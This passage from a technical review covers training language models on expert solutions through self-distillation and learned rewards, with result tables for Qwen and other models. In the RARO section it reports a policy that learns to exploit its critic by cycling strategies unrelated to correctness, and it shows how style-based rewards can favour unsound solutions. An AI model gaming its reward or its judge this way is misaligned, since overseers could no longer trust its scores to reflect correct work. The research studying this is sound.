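| Its solution | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5 |
| That algebra solution with an error that changes its answer | 29.6 |
| A wordier version of that algebra solution | 26.0 |
| Its final answer only | 15.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |
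| The same solution to 1 + 1 every time | 4.3 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |

Using one flawed algebra solution throughout training worked better than using the right solution to each problem. Qwen3-8B also improved more with solutions to other problems, rising from 20.4% to 41.4%, compared with 31.1% with the right solutions. A substantial worked example apparently changes how the scoring copy writes mathematics in general, and the student learns to write the same way.

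The collapse to 0.8% in the last row is odd. If both copies have the same weights, prompt and mode, their probabilities are identical, so the loss is zero and the student doesn't change, as Qiu and Agarwal point out about their own experiments. Something must therefore have differed between the two copies, perhaps the wording of the prompts or the way the software assembled them. The same difference could have lowered the other poor scores, so they are weak evidence that the context has to be serious mathematics. The finding that unrelated solutions help is more secure because Shrestha and Tessier found it independently at all three model sizes, although they saw no such benefit in science for the two smaller models.

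### Where the knowledge gets lost

The informed copy can use a human solution. Qiu and Agarwal took the hardest level of MATH, a dataset with human-written solutions, and kept the problems that each model had failed in all 12 attempts. They had the frozen copy write solutions to these problems in thinking mode. It succeeded in 0% to 3% of attempts when given only the problem, and in 41%, 64% and 59%, in order of model size, when also given the human solution.

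But a third of these improved answers closely reproduced the solution, and under half worked as arguments on their own. For OpenThoughts problems, where a model wrote the solutions, the figures were 10% and 88%. The two sets differ in difficulty as well as authorship, so the human style may not be the cause. The result is still a bad sign for terse solutions, because a copy that relies on the text can teach little to a student that can't see it.

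Qiu and Agarwal next cut off student attempts just after a verified mistake and had the copy continue. Having the solution raised the copy's recovery rate by 23 to 26 points. But when they asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, the copy with the solution flagged only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones, and the two larger models did worse at this with the solution than without it. The copy could use the solution to solve the problem again without recognising the mistake. So in the example of the four substitutions, the safeguard would usually fail.

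OPSD trains on the informed copy's probabilities, not its verbal judgments, so the copy could miss an error when asked and still give useful targets. Qiu and Agarwal also tested the probabilities. The gap between the two copies' probabilities poorly predicted whether an attempt was right, with accuracy close to chance in most settings. They also used the informed copy's probabilities to choose among four continuations just before a mistake. On OpenThoughts problems, this raised the later success rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 57% to 63%, but made no clear difference for the two larger models.

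Finally, they replaced some or all OPSD updates with SFT on verified corrections written by the informed copy. The student assigned the corrections higher probability but got no better at recovering from errors. When corrections replaced all the updates, average accuracy on the five competitions fell by 7.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.4 for Qwen3-8B. Using a control for the smaller model, they traced the drop to the text after the error. This fits with InT, where full continuations also did harm.

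### Losses in models that reason at length

In the studies above, the students mostly wrote short direct attempts during training. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, had students write in thinking mode instead and gave the informed copy solutions from OpenThoughts. All five models got worse on the three competitions. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and Qwen3-8B from 63.5% to 57.8%. OLMo-7B-Think lost the least, 0.8 points.

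The training attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens and the tests allowed 38,912, so the models might have lost the ability to use long traces. Kaur and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B under the same limit with probabilities from Qwen3-8B. The student's score rose to 39.2% when the larger model hadn't seen the solution but fell to 35.0% when it had, so the short limit alone doesn't explain the harm. When Qwen3-4B wrote its training attempts in direct mode, its score in thinking mode hardly changed.

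When answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models matched or beat their starting versions. At higher limits they fell behind because they stopped reasoning sooner. Showing the informed copy only the final answer instead of the full solution hurt performance less, but also brought smaller gains at low limits.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that training with the informed copy makes the student less likely to reconsider its reasoning. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student wrote "but" at a point where it gave the word about 300,000 times the probability that the informed larger model did. After training with that model, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. When the larger model was not given the solution, training left the rate almost unchanged.

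The substitution example predicts this behaviour, but it may be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that the informed copy also disfavoured such words in direct attempts, where training usually helped. When they removed these words from the loss in direct-mode training, neither the words' frequency nor the model's accuracy changed much. Repeating that test on long attempts, where the damage occurs, would be more informative. They did confirm the damage itself by showing that, with the same problems and solutions, switching from short direct attempts to long thinking ones turned gains into losses in both Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B.

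The losses also grow with training. When both copies were in thinking mode, Qiu and Agarwal's student models scored 1.9 to 3.6 points lower after 100 updates than at the start. Updating all the weights instead of a small added set didn't prevent the decline. Removing the cap on the divergence didn't either, so the cap can't be the only problem.

### Showing the informed copy less

Most follow-up methods show the informed copy the complete solution. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) says they adopted this default without justification. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the complete solution with much shorter hints. A large Qwen model read each solution and wrote three hints, which were not supposed to contain the answer. One named a method or theorem, one described the problem without choosing a method, and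 one gave only the area of mathematics and the kind of object involved. For the prime-number problem, the hints might be "remainders modulo 3", "find what all the composite values have in common" and "number theory, primes".

The table shows average accuracy on the three competitions in percent, using the best checkpoint for each test.

| Model | Untrained | Full solution | Method | Description | Area | Answer only |
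|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 43.9 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

For the two larger models, every hint did at least as well as the full solution, and the description and area hints kept their advantage on average over three training runs. But the area hint averages 18 tokens, compared with 657 for a solution, so it can contain almost none of the expert's reasoning. The informed copy worked in thinking mode and the student in direct mode, so these gains may come mostly from the difference in mode, as they did in the audits. If so, a short hint works better because it interferes less, not because it passes on the expert's knowledge more efficiently.

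*Is More Privileged Information Better?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the content of what the copy reads matters. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model turned each solution into an outline of the starting facts, the goal, the constraints and the steps, with what to do, when it is allowed and what results for each step. Students of a copy that saw the outline averaged 43.1%, 64.3% and 65.4% at the three Qwen3 sizes, compared with 41.1%, 61.7% and 63.6% when the copy saw the full solution. When the copy saw an outline of a different problem, the Qwen3-4B student scored 61.8%, the same as before training. When it saw the right outline with the steps out of order, the student scored 62.2%.

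These scores again come from the checkpoint that scored highest on each test. In another analysis, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used one checkpoint per model for all three tests. With the outline, the smallest model then scored 0.7 points lower than with the full solution, the middle one scored the same and the largest scored 0.7 points higher. Much of the outline's apparent benefit may therefore come from choosing a separate checkpoint for each test.

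The outline did reduce one side effect, in which the model refers to a reference solution, answer key or hint that it was not given. This happened in 2.2% of its answers to new problems after OPSD with full solutions, and in 0.4% after OPSD with outlines.

### Gains that need the solution

The best evidence that a solution can teach something comes from Purified OPSD, a modified method that Shen and colleagues developed and Qiu and Agarwal tested. It estimates which of the informed copy's preferences come from the solution text alone, gives those preferences less weight, and keeps the training target near what the model would write with only the problem. Qiu and Agarwal ran both copies in thinking mode, so the copies differed only in whether they had the solution. Without that difference the student would have learned nothing, so any gain had to depend on the solution.

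After 100 updates with the purified method, the three Qwen3 models scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting scores, while ordinary OPSD left them below. On two coding tests, Qwen3-4B scored 4.5 and 6.6 points higher with the purified method than with ordinary OPSD.

Robert and Qader describe another promising approach, by Kara and Ersoy, in which the informed copy gets a critique instead of the solution. The critique repeats the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones in the student's style. This scored 5.3 points higher than OPSD with the reference solution. The critique changes the informed copy's token probabilities mainly where the attempt goes wrong, whereas a full solution changes them at every token. A critic model wrote these critiques, but one could presumably base them on a human solution, much as InT does with its replacement steps.

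### What this means for human solutions

Most of these experiments used model-written solutions from OpenThoughts. Two used solutions closer to human writing. Most of the NuminaMath problems that Shrestha and Tessier used come from Olympiads and a forum where people post solutions, although people may not have written the final wording. With NuminaMath, the right solution helped the two smaller models in mathematics but gave the largest no consistent advantage.

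Another experiment by Qiu and Agarwal, which trained OLMo-3-7B-Think on MATH, is a clearer case. The model's average score was 55.8% before training, 52.4% after ordinary OPSD and 58.5% after the purified version, which beat the ordinary one in all three runs. People wrote the MATH solutions, so human text can apparently lower the model's scores under ordinary OPSD, as model text does, and raise them modestly under the purified version. But MATH is much easier than the Olympiad problems for which expert solutions matter most.

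Human solutions might suit OPSD better than long model traces because they are short. In experiments by Zhang, Chow and colleagues, a polished solution did slightly better than a full trace nearly ten times as long. But a small model may not follow human solutions well enough to give useful probabilities. A direct test would be to train a model with the purified method on expert solutions to problems it never solves, and compare the result with the same training on solutions to unrelated problems. OPSD never checks an answer, so the test could include proofs.

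## Can human solutions supply a reward where answers cannot be checked?

Hints, mixed reinforcement learning and repair mostly depend on a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. No such program exists for most written proofs, clinical explanations or poems, but collections of good examples often do. A model can learn a reward from these examples by comparing them with its own attempts. Such rewards have worked almost as well as an answer checker, though mainly on tasks with short final answers. The most direct test on longer human work used repairs to faulty programs. The learned reward taught the model to edit like a person but did not make its repairs correct more often.

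### A reward for resembling the expert

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train two models in turn. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator, or critic, which reads a trace and gives a probability D that it belongs with the expert's. They call the method R-AIRL (Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning), and its reward is

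r = log D − log(1 − D)

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about 2.2, 0.5 gives 0, and 0.1 gives −2.2. The two models pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

max over critics, min over policies: E[R(expert trace)] − E[R(policy trace)]

R is the average of r over a trace's tokens, so length alone doesn't increase it. Training the critic widens the gap between the two averages. GRPO then narrows the gap by making the policy's high-scoring traces more probable.

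The difficulty with human solutions shows up in the simplest case, where the critic compares equal numbers of expert and model texts and does so perfectly. D is then ρ / (ρ + π), where ρ and π are the probabilities that the expert and the policy would write the text, and the reward becomes

r = log ρ − log π

This reward depends only on how much more likely the expert is than the model to write the text, whatever the reason. In the prime-number problem, suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of the expert's solutions and 50% of the model's are sound. The expert opens with "If" 98% of the time and the model 2%. Otherwise, both open with "Let". If opening and soundness are independent, the rewards are as follows.

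| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sound, opens with "If" | 4.6 |
| Unsound, opens with "If" | 0.0 |
| Sound, opens with "Let" | −3.2 |
| Unsound, opens with "Let" | −7.8 |

An unsound solution in the expert's style earns a higher reward than a sound one in the model's style. But if the policy learns to open with "If" as often as the expert does, the opening no longer affects the reward, and a sound solution earns 0.7 while an unsound one earns −3.9. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) expect surface cues to affect the reward less as the model matches them, provided the critic is capable enough.

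That may not help much with human solutions, because the cue becomes useless only once the model has taken on the expert's style, and SFT on that style can damage a model's reasoning. A real solution also contains far more cues than its first word.

### R-AIRL still compares answers

Fanconi and colleagues therefore label a model's trace good if its final answer matches the expert's and bad if it doesn't, instead of training the critic to separate expert text from model text. They also add spoiled copies of the expert's traces to the bad examples. For GSM8K, a program flips signs, alters numbers or swaps the answer with an earlier result. For the other two datasets, ChatGPT wrote plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. The good and bad examples now both include the model's style and something like the expert's, so style alone is less useful for telling them apart.

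People wrote the GSM8K solutions, but language models wrote the reasoning for MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and for MedReason, which uses medical exam questions. Doctors checked the quality of the MedReason reasoning. The table shows pass@1 in percent for three instruction-tuned models. The last column gives their scores after training with a true answer checker.

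| Dataset | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, one score per trace | R-AIRL, a score every 15 tokens | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
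| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 71.8 |

On GSM8K, models trained with R-AIRL's learned reward scored within about three points of those trained with the checker. They also beat the SFT models by a large margin, but the results table has no scores for the untrained models, so part of that margin may arise because SFT made the models worse.

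The gains elsewhere were small or absent. The Qwen models improved on SFT by less than two points on MedReason, where each score's margin of error is more than two points. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower than it did with SFT on both MMLU-Pro and MedReason. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B scored 4.3% at best, compared with 3.1% after SFT, and on AIME 2024 SFT scored slightly higher.

Scoring every token was even riskier and reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. Their algorithm also averages the token scores and assigns one advantage to the whole trace, so the policy got a noisy reward that did not show which step was wrong.

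Fanconi and colleagues say that R-AIRL needs no external verifier, because the answer it compares against comes from the demonstration. On GSM8K, though, an answer checker makes the same comparison. Including this comparison raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 31% to 56%, and the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding the spoiled copies raised that correlation to 0.54 and lowered the reward's correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11, but hardly changed accuracy.

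R-AIRL as it stands doesn't apply to proofs, because a proof has no final answer to compare. A model could still make spoiled copies of an expert's proof by inserting errors, but whether these would be enough by themselves is untested, because the run without answer comparison didn't use them either. MedReason doesn't settle the matter for medicine, because its questions have answers that a program can match.

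The learned reward can also be used to choose among finished attempts, which may suit proofs better. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each GSM8K question from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing the answer with the highest reward raised accuracy by 11.3 points. A simple majority vote raised it by 15.6 points, but voting can't be used on proofs, because no two are the same.

### A critic that never sees the reasoning

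In RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), the method of Cai and colleagues, the critic sees only answers. The policy can reason at any length before it answers, and because the critic doesn't see that reasoning, the reward can't directly push the reasoning towards the expert's style. The critic also reasons before it tries to pick out the expert's answer, and it can declare a tie. These are the rewards for the mathematical tasks.

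| Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Takes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |

If the two answers are the same, the critic can only guess, which gives it an average reward of 0.5. Declaring a tie gives it a higher reward unless it is over 55% sure of its choice. The tie option also makes the policy's training more stable, because if the critic had to guess, one correct attempt might receive a reward of 1 and an identical one 0.

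Cai and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the example answers. DeepMath is a large collection of mathematics problems, from which they kept only the final answers and not the reasoning. For poetry, they took about 40,000 published human poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first two tasks, and for poetry the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

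| Task | Model size | Untrained | SFT | RARO | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

SFT is a weak baseline here because it trained the models to give answers without reasoning first. A fairer baseline rewards the policy when its reasoning raises the probability it assigns to the expert's answer. This method needs neither a critic nor a checker, and it reached 49.3% on DeepMath at 7 billion parameters, eight points behind RARO. It scored only 2.2% on Countdown and 3.9% on poetry.

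On DeepMath, the critic saw only two short answers, so style could hardly have misled it, but it was still far from a perfect checker. In the ablation runs, it eventually declared a tie in about 70% of comparisons, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 41% of the test problems, so many of those ties probably involved wrong answers.

The policy also learned to exploit the critic in ways unrelated to correctness. It cycled through a few strategies, returning to an old one once the critic no longer detected it. Cai and colleagues keep every past answer and draw half of the critic's comparisons from this store. Without the store, training collapsed and the smallest model reached only 35.4% on DeepMath.

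Poetry is the only one of the three tasks with human demonstrations, and the only one without a checkable answer. Training on poetry was less stable, and both models' rewards kept rising and falling. It is unclear what the critic learned. In the one printed example, it describes one poem as referring directly to the *Titanic*, but then describes the same poem as one "which doesn't explicitly use tragedy" when faulting the other by comparison. The policy's poems did better over training when GPT-5 judged them, which suggests that the policy learned more than how to exploit its own critic. However, GPT-5 may favor certain styles, and no human readers judged the poems.

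### Rewarding the expert's next step

A reward can also come straight from the text, with no critic to train. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, cut each expert solution into steps. The model gets the problem and the expert's earlier steps, thinks privately, then writes the next step. Its reward is

2M / T

where T is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's, and M is the total length of the stretches they share. A standard text-comparison program finds the longest shared stretch, then looks for more on either side of it. A badly formatted response earns −1. The private thinking earns nothing either way, so the model can keep its own way of reasoning.

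This needs no final answer, so in principle it would work for proofs, but it measures wording. Suppose the expert's next step in the prime-number problem is "so 3 divides p² + 2" and the program compares whole words and symbols.

| Model's step | True? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| so 3 divides p² + 2 | Yes | 1.00 |
| so 3 divides p² + 1 | No | 0.83 |
| hence p² + 2 is a multiple of 3 | Yes | 0.40 |

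If the last two rows came from the same group of rollouts, GRPO would favor the false one.

The method still helped a little. Deng and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 1,000 hard questions. The model's average on four mathematics tests rose from 24.6% to 27.6%, and ordinary RLVR afterwards raised it to 28.3%. RLVR alone left the average at 24.5%, and SFT on the same solutions lowered it to between 16% and 17%. Comparing whole solutions instead of single steps gave 25.9%.

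These averages count each competition twice, once for a single attempt per problem and once for the mean of 32 attempts. Counting each competition once, using the more reliable 32-attempt mean, shrinks the gain over the untrained model from 3.0 points to 1.5. The gain also depended on dropping groups in which all the rewards were nearly equal. Without that filter, the average was 24.7%.

Wording is a better guide for software agents, because their steps are commands that a computer must run exactly as written. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 5,000 coding sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given the files that needed changing, the model fixed 14.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, up from 5.8%. Wording is a worse guide for human proofs, where the same step can be written in many ways and the boundaries between steps are often unclear. Deng and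 colleagues list their method's reliance on clearly separated steps as a limitation.

### Small edits, wrong fixes

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether a critic learns style or substance from people. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to fix faulty programs, using 22,000 fixes people wrote for programming competitions. The critic, a copy of the same model, saw the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, but not the reasoning.

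When the critic's score was the only reward, the model learned to make small changes, as people do, but its fixes were no more likely to work. Damani and colleagues conclude that editing style is easier to imitate than correctness, because the size of a change is visible in the examples but the reason a fix works is not. With unit tests as the only reward, the model got more fixes right but rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to. Multiplying the two rewards raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the changes about as small as the human ones.

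So the style came from the human examples and the correctness from the tests. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) similarly uses a critic to score sections of reasoning for soundness, but still checks the answer by exact match.

Bou and colleagues are more optimistic. Their critic also receives only answers, and the probability it outputs is the policy's only reward. With Qwen3 models, training this way matched training with a true checker on multiplying four-digit numbers, working out a molecule's formula from a text code for its structure, and writing arithmetic expressions that equal a target number. On the arithmetic expressions, training with a 32-billion-parameter critic eventually outperformed training with the checker. This took 4,000 training steps, and Bou and colleagues deliberately trained their method for longer than the runs with a checker.

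These results don't contradict those of Damani and colleagues. A number or a formula leaves little room for style, as Bou and colleagues point out, so a critic can learn only from differences in correctness. Repaired programs can vary much more in style. The critics also differ in size, and the obvious next experiment would be to try a much larger critic on the human bug fixes.

Bou and colleagues did test longer human text, using summaries of research grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The model wrote each summary from the grant's title. Scientists found its summaries harder to tell from real ones than summaries by leading commercial models. This shows that the model's summaries resembled real ones, which is what the reward measures, but not whether the proposed research was good.

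### Rewriting the examples first

If a critic can identify human solutions by their style, one remedy is to rewrite them before giving them to the critic. No experiment has compared rewards learned from original and rewritten human solutions, so most of what follows is inference.

Rewriting only the expert's side would probably replace one set of cues with another, because a critic could learn to recognise the rewriter's phrases as easily as the expert's. The text would probably remain recognisable even if the policy did the rewriting, since Zhao, Zhao and colleagues found that retelling a hard solution removed little of the mismatch.

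It seems safer to pass both the human and the model solutions through the same rewriter. Damani and colleagues did something like this in a second experiment, on short stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reduced each story to a brief description, and the critic compared descriptions of human stories with descriptions of the model's, so it could no longer use the original wording to identify the source. For a proof, the description might be "works with remainders modulo 3, then treats p = 3 separately". That keeps the expert's method but doesn't show whether each step follows. A fuller rewrite would keep the steps, but the rewriter might then fix a gap in the policy's proof, and the policy would earn a reward for an argument it didn't make.

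Rewriting can remove the coach's ideas along with the phrasing, and the inferred reward then no longer describes what the coach was after. The formula for a perfect critic gives zero reward wherever ρ equals π, that is, wherever the rewritten examples and the policy's own attempts are equally likely to contain something. This is the aim for phrasing, but it applies to ideas as well. If the policy rewrites a geometry proof and replaces the coach's extra line with the coordinates it would have used anyway, the critic has no difference left to reward. If a stronger model does the rewriting, the reward will favor that model's methods.

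Deng and colleagues ran this risk, though with model-written solutions. Before training, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each solution as numbered steps with titles, instructing it to follow the original and not to solve the problem itself. They didn't test how much their result depended on this rewriting. The similarity reward would have encouraged the policy to imitate Gemini's wording of each step, along with any changes Gemini made to the method despite its instructions.

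It is also not always clear which features are only style. Human programmers tend to make small edits, but a colleague reviewing the code would want small edits too. A rewrite that hid the size of an edit would have removed the most useful thing the critic learned.

Spoiled copies avoid some of these problems because they leave the expert's good solutions unchanged and give the bad examples the same style, so the critic can't use style to tell them apart. But terse human proofs raise a new difficulty. The natural way to spoil a proof is to delete a justification, and experts often omit justifications themselves, so both the good and bad examples would contain gaps. Expanding the proofs first might make the inserted gaps easier to detect. Mendes and colleagues expand solutions first for DAIL, but they don't learn a reward.

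Researchers could test all of this on problems with known answers, as long as the answers stay out of training. They could learn one reward from the original human solutions, one from solutions rewritten on the expert's side only, one with both sides rewritten, and one with spoiled copies. They could then measure how closely each reward correlates with correctness, length and format. They could also check whether the policy still uses the experts' methods, which accuracy alone wouldn't show.
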